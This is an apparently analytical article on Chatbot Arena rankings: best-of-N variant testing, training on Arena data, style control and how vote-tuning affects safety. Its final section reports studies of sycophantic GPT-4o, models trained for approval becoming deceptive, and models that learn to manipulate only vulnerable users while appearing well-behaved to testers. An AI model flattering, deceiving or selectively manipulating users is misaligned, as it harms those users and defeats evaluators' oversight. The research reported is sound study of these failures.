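Singh and colleagues estimated the effect by simulating a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. The main text and an appendix report that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper reports a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants.

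These figures can't both describe the same simulation, since testing ten variants should raise a score less than testing 20. If 20 variants add 50 points, the formula above implies a combined spread of about 27 points, and ten variants would add about 41 points. The figure of 100 may be left over from an earlier version, because Arena's reply disputes a claim of "100+ points". The abstract of Singh and colleagues' NeurIPS version gives neither number. The figure of 50 points for 20 variants is better supported.

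Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data and using identical submissions. It reports a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as fresh votes arrive. As a rough check, the formula gives a gain of about 14 points. For evenly matched models, the noise in a score after n votes is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes, and the formula multiplies this by 2.25, the value of e_N for 50 variants.

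Arena's figure of 11 points is a little lower, possibly because of ties. Counting a tie as half a win for each side makes scores less noisy, and if about 40% of votes were ties, the 14 points would become 11.

The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates a gain of 17.7 points for the same case, 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. This is higher than 14 because Singh and colleagues used a standard approximation for the largest of N draws, √(2 ln N), which overestimates it at these values of N. The two sides' estimates for luck alone are therefore 11 and 18 points, with 14 in between, so they hardly disagree on the narrow statistical question.

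Large gains appear only when the variants truly differ. When τ is 20 points, the appendix gives a gain of about 56 points from 50 variants. The more exact formula gives 47, of which about 43 are real and only four are luck. True differences therefore increase the winner's total lead but reduce the part due to luck, because a clearly better variant can win without it. Calling all 47 points "bias", as the appendix in effect does, is misleading.

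Arena made this objection in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. Arena argued that the simulation mixes up differences between models with noise in their scores, and that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". It also complained that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width was chosen freely, without using the Bradley–Terry model. The revised paper describes simulated battles and scores fitted with Bradley–Terry, which answers the complaint about the method. However, the spread among the variants is still an assumption, and it determines most of the result.

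Arena is right that a developer does not mislead customers by finding its best variant and releasing it. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Once fresh votes have removed the effect of luck from the scores, the ranking correctly shows which released models Arena's voters prefer.

The ranking then doesn't show which developer builds better models. Singh and colleagues simulated two companies, one of which had the stronger family of models on average but submitted only one model. The other tested several variants, published the best, and ranked higher. In the example with 27 variants, a company that chooses among its candidates without seeing Arena votes forgoes a lasting gain of 25 points. That would be a large handicap on the November 2026 text board, where first place led fifteenth by 34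 points.

### Two pairs of Aya models

To test the effect on the live platform, Singh and colleagues submitted pairs of Cohere's models in March 2025. The first pair was two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The second was two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B that had both reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection.

| Pair | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Models ranked in between |
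|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copies | 1,052 (±21/22) | 1,069 (±19/23) | 17 | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, two variants | 1,059 (±18/23) | 1,097 (±29/25) | 38 | 9 |

Arena's main objection to the first experiment was that the original write-up left out the uncertainty intervals, which overlap. The revised paper includes them. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points for each score and about 15 for the gap between them. Two identical models would then differ by 17 points or more roughly a quarter of the time.

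The result is therefore quite ordinary, and both sides can use it. Arena can say that its intervals worked as they should, while Singh and colleagues can say that a developer allowed to keep the higher score would have passed four competitors without improving anything. The experiment confirms that luck affects scores, but a single pair is far too little to measure the average effect. The formula suggests a gain of about six points when a developer picks the better of two such copies.

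The 32B pair is closer to what developers do. Its intervals also overlap, but only slightly, and two equally good models would differ by 38 points by chance only about 3% of the time. Voters probably did prefer one variant, although both had been strong candidates in Cohere's internal tests.

However, the true difference is probably smaller than 38 points. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "the extreme ends" of those obtained, and the higher one is subject to the selection effect that the experiment was meant to demonstrate. The paper does not report collecting a new batch of votes for both variants, which would have shown how much of the gap was real.

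### Later work on luck and selection

Research in 2026 has mostly confirmed the basic mechanism, while adding conditions that make a single headline number hard to defend.

Hays and colleagues at MIT measured the effect in ranks instead of points. They took Arena's scores from 1 January 2026, treated them as the models' true strengths, and simulated new votes. Then they added one to five identical copies of a model and recorded the rank of its best copy. With one extra copy, some models gained seven or more places. The effect was larger on boards such as coding, where each pair of models had been compared at most 30 times on average, and for models with scores close to those of many others.

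Hays and colleagues assumed, in Arena's favor, that the Bradley–Terry model describes voters perfectly. In their setting, unlike in private testing, every copy appears on the public leaderboard. But the advantage comes from the same source, because each copy is another chance to score high by luck and the developer cares only about the best one.

Hays and colleagues also propose requiring each developer to rank its own models, with no model allowed to score higher than any model its developer ranked above it. A second identical copy then brings almost no advantage, because the developer has to name its favourite in advance, and if the favourite does badly, its low score also caps the copy. However, a developer who doesn't know which of its models is better can make the resulting ranking less accurate. They therefore suggest a version that ignores the developer's order once there are enough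 votes to tell the models apart.

Even if every developer submitted only one model, the top score would probably be inflated, because the model that ranks first is likely to have been helped by luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this "rank-induced bias". Among models of equal ability, scores near the top of a leaderboard tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. The bias comes from sampling noise, so keeping the test questions secret does not help. Best-of-N selection adds to this distortion, which every noisy ranking already has.

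Related variants also tend to get the same questions wrong. On a fixed benchmark, where every variant answers the same questions, a favorable set raises all their scores together, so the developer gains less by picking the best one. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates this effect for a developer who claims to beat a given rival. Depending on how similar the variants are, 27 related attempts require the same extra margin over the rival as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

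How similar the variants are depends on how the score is calculated. Yang and Chen found a correlation of about 0.90 among five differently fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B when they pooled the questions from two tests. The correlation fell to 0.46 for the average of the two test scores, the kind of number a leaderboard ranks by. The smaller test, with 1,319 mathematics problems, accounted for 91% of the noise in that average, and the variants agreed much less on it.

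This discount should be smaller on Arena, where different voters judge each variant on different prompts. The luck in each variant's score is then close to independent of the luck in the others, as the best-of-N formula assumes.

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden attempts it would take before a published lead lost its statistical support. They examined 394 claims that one model was better than the next one down on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks downloadable models on fixed tests. Only three claims passed an ordinary statistical test, even with no allowance for hidden variants. One of those three would no longer pass if the developer had tried three or more variants. Private selection is therefore a secondary concern for most neighbouring models on that leaderboard, because the gaps between them were already too small to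 pass the test.

### Training on Arena data

Besides helping developers choose a winner, private testing gives them more prompts from real users. A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives the user's prompt from each of the model's battles, so entering more variants brings in more prompts. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's intake rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers gets less, and has to ask Arena for up to 20% of the data involving its models.

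The resulting differences are large. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Arena objected that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8% when it was actually 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper's 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Under either definition, OpenAI and Google together received about two fifths of the data. Arena says that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the largest labs often have several of them.

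A developer can use one month's Arena prompts to predict some of the next month's, because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model. The training runs were equally long and differed only in their share of Arena data. Each model then answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

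| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's often-quoted figure of 112% is the relative increase from the first win rate to the last. The first 30% of Arena data brought most of the gain. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, did not improve.

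Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result can't support a claim about scores on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had defended using ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings. That correlation describes how well ArenaHard orders existing models, but the test may stop tracking human votes once a model has been trained on the same kind of prompts.

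An AI judge also introduces errors that a longer test does not remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions can shift a result. In one application to safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. A developer who uses a single AI judge to pick the best of many variants will therefore partly select for whatever that judge overrates, and new questions won't remove this advantage the way new human votes remove luck on Arena. Using Arena data, Messing found that a better designed set of AI judgments reduced the room for this kind of gaming by roughly 43%.

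The experiment has another weakness, which Arena did not mention in its reply. Arena's prompts replaced a mixture of training data covering instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. Ordinary English chat data from another source might also have raised the ArenaHard score, but the experiment did not include a fourth model to test this. The flat MMLU result also does not prove that the gain was useless outside Arena, since a model can become much more helpful in conversation without learning new facts.

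Still, a jump of 26 percentage points is hard to dismiss. With 500 prompts, the sampling error of each win rate is only about two points, and Singh and colleagues did not try to find the best mixture or training settings. The experiment makes it likely that Arena data helps a model on Arena-like prompts, though nobody has yet measured the gain with human votes. Such a gain would raise the average μ of all the developer's variants before any selection, and fresh votes would not remove it.

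## How much of a preference score is style, and can it be subtracted?

New votes remove the luck from a score but not the effect of voters' tastes, such as a preference for long answers with bullet points. Arena tries to subtract that effect with style control, the correction that moved the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth. It is harder to tell whether the correction was the right size.

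### Two regressions

LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, introduced style control in August 2024. Its *Does style matter?* begins with the puzzle of why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high at the time, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested.

The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula, whose only input is which two models wrote the answers. As a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, it reads:

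P(left wins) = S(β_left − β_right), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each model's β is its strength, on a scale where one unit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Arena points. Style control adds four terms:

P(left wins) = S(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z's measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, LMSYS computes (left − right)/(left + right), where left and right are the answers' lengths in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A 20-token gap therefore counts for more between short answers, giving 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS treats the other three features the same way, then rescales all four so that one unit is one standard deviation.

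A computer fits the βs and γs together, using the same votes and the same penalty for wrong predictions as before. All models share the same γs, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the βs. This ranking is meant to show how the models would rank if both answers in every battle had the same length and formatting.

Each model's β already absorbs its average performance, so the regression has to estimate the γs from variation around that average, such as whether a model beats its usual rivals more often when its answer is longer than usual. It then applies those estimates to lasting differences in style between models. Most doubts about the method concern this step.

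LMSYS fitted the equation with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Feature | γ, all four features | γ, formatting only | γ, length only | One standard deviation in Arena points (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – | 3 |

Length affects preference scores more than any other style feature. When two models are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation wins about 56% of the time. That advantage equals 43 rating points, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place on the November 2026 text leaderboard.

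The coefficient for lists more than triples when length is left out of the equation. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient then includes some of the effect of length. The split between length and formatting therefore depends on which features the analyst includes, and adding features that nobody has included yet could also change it.

### What moved in 2024

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
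|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These are overall ranks from August 2024, and the models are now obsolete. The first four shared sixth place with at least one other model, because Arena gives equal ranks to models whose uncertainty intervals overlap. Grok-2-mini was therefore tied with several models before it fell twelve places.

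The table suggests that formatting matters as well as length. Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the correction for length and eight from the correction for formatting, so voters seem to have marked it down more for plain text than for brevity. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its own numbers hardly support this. The model stayed sixth overall and rose from fourth to third on hard prompts.

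Correcting for style moved many models in the middle of the table a long way, but ChatGPT-4o-latest ranked first with and without every correction.

### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji count and tone to the equation. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. With these features included, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell in the rankings, and the more sober Claude 3.7 rose.

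Length kept nearly all its weight, with a coefficient of 0.238. The coefficients for tone ran from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive. Emojis may go along with a cheerful tone that voters like, but they seem to add almost nothing once the equation accounts for tone, with a coefficient of −0.004.

Chen and colleagues also published raw win rates. Each cell gives the percentage of battles that the row's tone won against the column's tone.

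| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

Answers with a neutral tone lost to those with every other tone except negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because users had requested that tone, for instance by telling the chatbot to "roast" them.

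These raw percentages don't isolate the effect of tone, because they also reflect which models write cheerfully, how good those models are and how long their answers run. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 98 Arena points, far more than the small regression coefficients would suggest.

### Which boards use the correction

In April 2025 style control was still optional, and the headline result was Maverick's second place without it. Arena's relaunch announcement in May mentions style control as a feature but does not call it the default. It was evidently the default on at least some boards by 26 August, when Arena made an exception for its search board. Arena had noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently, and it returned that board to the ordinary regression while it studied the difference. The changelog starts in mid-July 2025 and has no entry for the switch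 to default, so the change probably came between April and July.

According to the description of its public dataset, Arena computes style-controlled versions of its text, vision, search and document boards. In October 2026, the *Chatbot Arena* page on the tracking site LLM Reference still labelled style control the "default view" of the text board. The changelog has no entry ending the exception for search.

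The boards for web programming, images and video have no style-controlled version, so if a developer tunes a variant for visual polish on the web programming board, its score gets no statistical correction. It is not obvious how style control would work on these boards, since the appearance of a web page or a picture is a large part of what voters are asked to judge.

### Does it subtract the right amount?

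The votes behind style control are observational, since nobody randomly assigned models to write long or short answers. LMSYS acknowledged that length may accompany quality, and gave the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. In that case, the length term includes an effect that belongs to the content, and the correction lowers thorough models' scores too much. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials. Eight months later, Chen and colleagues described their own analysis as still observational.

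*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones but had no matching advantage in safety-critical quality. Voters sometimes reward length for its own sake, and ordinary head-to-head comparison data can't distinguish those votes from votes for a fuller explanation.

A cleaner test is to change only the style of one model and see whether the corrected score stays put. Dubois and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit an equation with three parts:

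P(model beats baseline) = S(model difference + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction difficulty)

The tanh function levels off for large values, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. To test the result, they prompted each model to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible.

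| Model | Uncorrected win rate, concise to detailed | Corrected win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

A one-sentence instruction to be detailed rather than concise had raised the GPT-4 Turbo preview's score by 41 percentage points, and the correction cut this gap to ten. The results are much less convincing for the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, whose gaps narrowed by only two or three points, and the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo grew slightly. The correction does better in relative terms. Claude 2.1 had scored 2.7 times as high when told to be detailed as when told to be concise, and the correction reduced this to 1.7 times. Some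 gap should remain, because a model told to be brief leaves out things that a reader may want.

The correction's better known result was to raise AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had been overrating length compared with human voters, but weaker evidence that the correction isolates substance, because Arena voters also favored longer answers. The improvement was only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.07).

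Dubois and colleagues also limited how far the length term can move for any one model, because a developer could otherwise game the correction by shortening the model's answers to questions it handles badly. The correction would then treat those losses as an effect of length and raise the model's score. Arena's version is less vulnerable because all models share one length coefficient, which a single developer can hardly shift.

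### What a second platform and a lottery add

Scale AI, a data company, applies the same idea on its own leaderboard, Showdown. Users chat with a model of their choice, and Showdown occasionally offers them an anonymous comparison with another one. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows that users tended to prefer longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

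Scale's Showdown leaderboard corrects for length, formatting and loading time. With all three corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat took the lead. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth with the formatting correction alone, but was ninth again with all three. It rose partly because its API did not consistently format answers in Markdown, the markup that chat windows turn into headings and lists, and Scale used the raw output. A developer could probably have gained some votes by adding one line to the system prompt asking for Markdown, without changing the model's weights.

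Loading time is the questionable item on Scale's list. Slower answers did better on Showdown, and Scale AI suggests that users subconsciously interpret a long wait as a sign of deep thought. Correcting for loading time lowered the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. But if slow models win because the extra reasoning improves their answers, this correction removes real quality from their scores.

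*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) supports that second reading. It studied compar:IA, an arena run by the French Ministry of Culture, where overloaded providers sometimes delayed answers regardless of their content. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers had no detectable advantage, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. Showdown's users may differ from compar:IA's, but waiting itself is a doubtful explanation for the success of slow models.

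The same study includes something close to the randomized trial that LMSYS had hoped for, although it tested how answers were delivered, not their length or formatting. From March 2026, when a visitor to compar:IA opened with a prompt identical to one the model had already answered, the platform randomly either showed a new answer as the model wrote it or displayed a stored answer from the same model all at once.

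Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 265 texts that visitors had seen appear both gradually and all at once. The identical text won 57% of its decisive votes in the gradual version and 29% in the instant version. Voters also called the instant version less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect.

On Arena's scale, this difference is about 200 points, nearly five times the effect of one standard deviation of length. This doesn't mean Arena's scores are off by anywhere near that much, since chatbots normally show their answers gradually rather than all at once. But the experiment shows that a feature missing from LMSYS's equation can outweigh all four that are in it. It also shows that voters' stated reasons are a poor guide to whether they are judging style or substance.

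### Tuning what the equation leaves out

Style control can correct only for features that someone has listed and measured, so a developer that knows the list can tune features that aren't on it. Tone was one of these features until April 2025, and Arena's current help page doesn't specify whether the default correction now covers it.

Ordinary training can produce this kind of tuning without anyone planning it. Developers often train a reward model, an AI system that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined the data that reward models learn from. In 49,865 Arena battles, the preferred answer averaged 192 words and the rejected one 160. Human voters also tended to prefer bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. Unlike GPT-4, they did not favour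 emojis or links. The emoji result fits the near-zero coefficient that Chen and colleagues found for emojis on Arena.

Zhang and colleagues then made 200 pairs of answers for each feature, with the answers in a pair differing only in that feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, with emojis 86.75% and with a list 75.75%. Since nothing else differed, hidden differences in quality can't explain these preferences. But the judge was an AI, and human voters might be less easily swayed.

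Very little data is enough to pass such a preference on to a reward model. A reward model trained on data without lists scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. After Zhang and colleagues added examples that favoured lists, amounting to 0.7% of the data, that figure rose to 77.5%. Chatbots trained with the resulting reward models used more bold text and lists, and so did the chatbot trained with the reward model that had no added examples. Training changes formatting first because it is easier to change than the quality of an answer.

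A developer that trains on Arena votes will therefore tend to get a model with the style Arena voters like, including any parts of that style that the correction misses because nobody has identified them.

### Is style a bias at all?

Style is only partly a nuisance, despite what the word "control" suggests, because a clear layout helps users read the answers. Arena now writes that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", and that the deeper worry is answers whose polish hides their errors.

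*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) treats style as part of the product. Caoui used Arena votes to estimate how much users benefited from changes in the available models between July 2024 and July 2025. More capable models accounted for 61% of the average user's gain. Most of the rest came from tone, readability and formatting, which made up a larger share for everyday advice than for programming. On this view, a ranking that subtracts all style leaves out something users value.

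Caoui also found that voters' taste in style varies greatly with the prompt. They liked complex language in answers about mathematics and code, but disliked it in most practical advice. Taste also varies from person to person. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight in participants' ratings than any other feature. In their comments, 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity. Those who more often asked for shorter answers gave length less weight.

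Arena's single length coefficient averages over all of this. Arena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025, but a stable average still subtracts too little from a wordy model for users who want short answers and too much for users who want detail.

In July 2026 Arena added a more direct check on substance. It samples battles, extracts the claims that can be verified on the web, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The model with the more accurate claims wins the "factuality battle", and the combined ranking gives these results a 25% weight alongside human votes. Arena checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and found only a weak positive correlation between how much voters like a model and how accurate it is. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie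 5.1 dropped sharply as the weight on accuracy rose.

This approach checks for errors directly, so it doesn't require guessing which stylistic features mislead voters. But about a quarter of text battles contained no checkable claim, and a correct answer can still be unhelpful. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), users also have to switch the option on, so the default ranking still measures preference.

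### Applying it to a tuned variant

Suppose a developer's chat-tuned variant scores 80 points above the version it releases, and the variant's answers are one standard deviation longer, with one standard deviation more lists, headers and bold text. Using the August 2024 coefficients, style control would remove 43 points for length and 13 for formatting, leaving 24. Better content could explain those 24 points, but so could a warmer tone or chance.

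This is useful to a customer because it suggests that more than half of the advertised lead came from presentation. A system prompt asking for detailed, well-formatted answers might recover some of that portion.

The corrected score is no better than the raw score for identifying which model was tested. Two unrelated models can easily get the same corrected score, and a single model's score can change with its instructions. With the same weights, the GPT-4 Turbo preview scored 41.9% on length-controlled AlpacaEval when instructed to be brief and 51.6% when instructed to be detailed.

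## Does tuning a model to win comparisons change its safety behaviour?

Training a model to give more likeable answers can also change how often it flatters users, invents facts or helps with fraud. A developer that tunes one variant to win votes and releases another therefore can't assume that safety results for one hold for the other.

Comparing the experimental and released versions of Llama 4 Maverick would be an ideal test. If anyone has compared their safety, the result has not featured in the public debate about them. Outsiders could not run the experimental version on a safety benchmark because Meta never offered it for download. The battles Arena published mainly show how it chatted, so the evidence has to come from other models.

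### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

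OpenAI had tuned the update for its own customers and shipped it to them rather than submitting it to a leaderboard, so the tested and released models were, as far as anyone knows, the same. The case is relevant because it shows how tuning for approval can affect a product, and which tests fail to detect the effect.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely when they score highly on a set of reward signals. The April update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

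OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The later account is more useful because it adds that each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. Those results did not predict the model's behaviour once the changes were combined.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who chat with each candidate model said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether a model would directly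 help malicious users do harm.

OpenAI sided with the users over the experts, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check on this update. It relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model that had just been trained on thumbs-up ratings would naturally do well on such measures of approval.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. For part of that time, some users presumably had the new weights with the changed system prompt. Sycophancy tests run on Saturday and on Monday morning could have given quite different results for "GPT-4o" even though the weights were the same.

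Neither account reports sycophancy rates before and after the update, or an experiment that removed one change at a time. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The episode shows that an update tuned partly for approval made the model worse in a way that matters for safety, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up signal.

### Training for a simulated audience

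Experiments can isolate the effect of approval. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another AI model, playing customers, voters and readers, chose between competing versions, and El and Zou trained the two models on the winners. In a second form of training, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons. An AI judge then checked the texts for claims that the source material didn't support and for other harmful content.

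| Task | Gain with the audience | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The training made the models less truthful, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. It didn't reward lying itself, but an invented product feature makes a better pitch, and the audience had no way to check whether the feature was real.

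The percentages in the last column are relative increases, so a behaviour can rise by 188.6% and still be rare. The audience was also artificial, and persuading strangers to buy something invites more exaggeration than answering a question does, so a chat model tuned on Arena votes might change less. The mechanism should still apply wherever voters can't tell a true claim from a plausible one. Arena's own fact-checking found only a weak link between how much voters like a model and how accurate it is.

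An earlier experiment more closely resembles the GPT-4o case. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated thumbs-up ratings in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned approval. In one version, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, and the model learned to identify them from the conversation, manipulate them, and behave properly with everyone else.

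The trained model had become dangerous for a few people, but standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed little change. A tester who sampled ordinary conversations would also see two well-behaved variants. This makes it risky to apply safety results from one variant to another. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety training and filtering the training data with an AI judge. Both helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation only became subtler.

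### How voters treat refusals and flattery

How tuning for votes changes a model's safety depends partly on how voters judge refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) examined this using nearly 50,000 Arena battles. A classifier sorted refusals into ethical ones, where the model declines because the request is improper, and technical ones, where it lacks some ability. Ethical refusals won significantly less often than technical refusals or ordinary answers. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, for example about something illegal, and when the model explained its refusal in detail.

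Voters therefore don't penalize all caution equally, and part of the penalty is probably fair. Many ethical refusals on Arena are responses to harmless questions that the model misread. A developer could gain votes by training its model to refuse harmless questions less often and to explain its other refusals better, which would improve the model without making it less safe. But a developer can also gain votes, with less skill, by dropping justified refusals.

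Developers have an incentive to make a variant refuse less, because doing so could raise its Arena score. Suppose a variant refuses 2% of prompts and wins 10% of those battles. If it answered those prompts and won half of the battles instead, its overall win rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points, which is about six Arena points when the win rate is near 50%. That is less than a developer can expect to gain by luck from testing ten variants, but the gain from answering would last, and it can move a model up several places when scores on the leaderboard are close.

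In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that AI judges rated ethical refusals considerably more favourably than human users did. A variant tuned against an AI judge could therefore refuse more often than one tuned against human votes, even if both started from the same checkpoint.

When a model flatters a user, the person voting is also the person harmed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A vote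 after such a conversation would reward the flattery that OpenAI had to withdraw.

Arena battles are mostly shorter and less personal than that, so they may reward flattery less. Arena's style analysis found small coefficients for a positive tone, which is consistent with this, although a cheerful tone is different from agreement with a bad decision.

### When preference tuning helped

Training on human preferences is also how developers first made chat models safer. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind ChatGPT's immediate predecessor. On a test of common misconceptions, the tuned models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as the untuned GPT-3. When answers had to come from a supplied text, they made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When instructed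 to be respectful, they produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.

These gains came from paid labellers who had written guidelines and time to read, whereas Arena voters have no guidelines and no duty to check the answers. The gains were also measured against a raw model that had not been trained to hold a conversation. They therefore don't show that another round of tuning would improve a model that is already polite and fairly honest.

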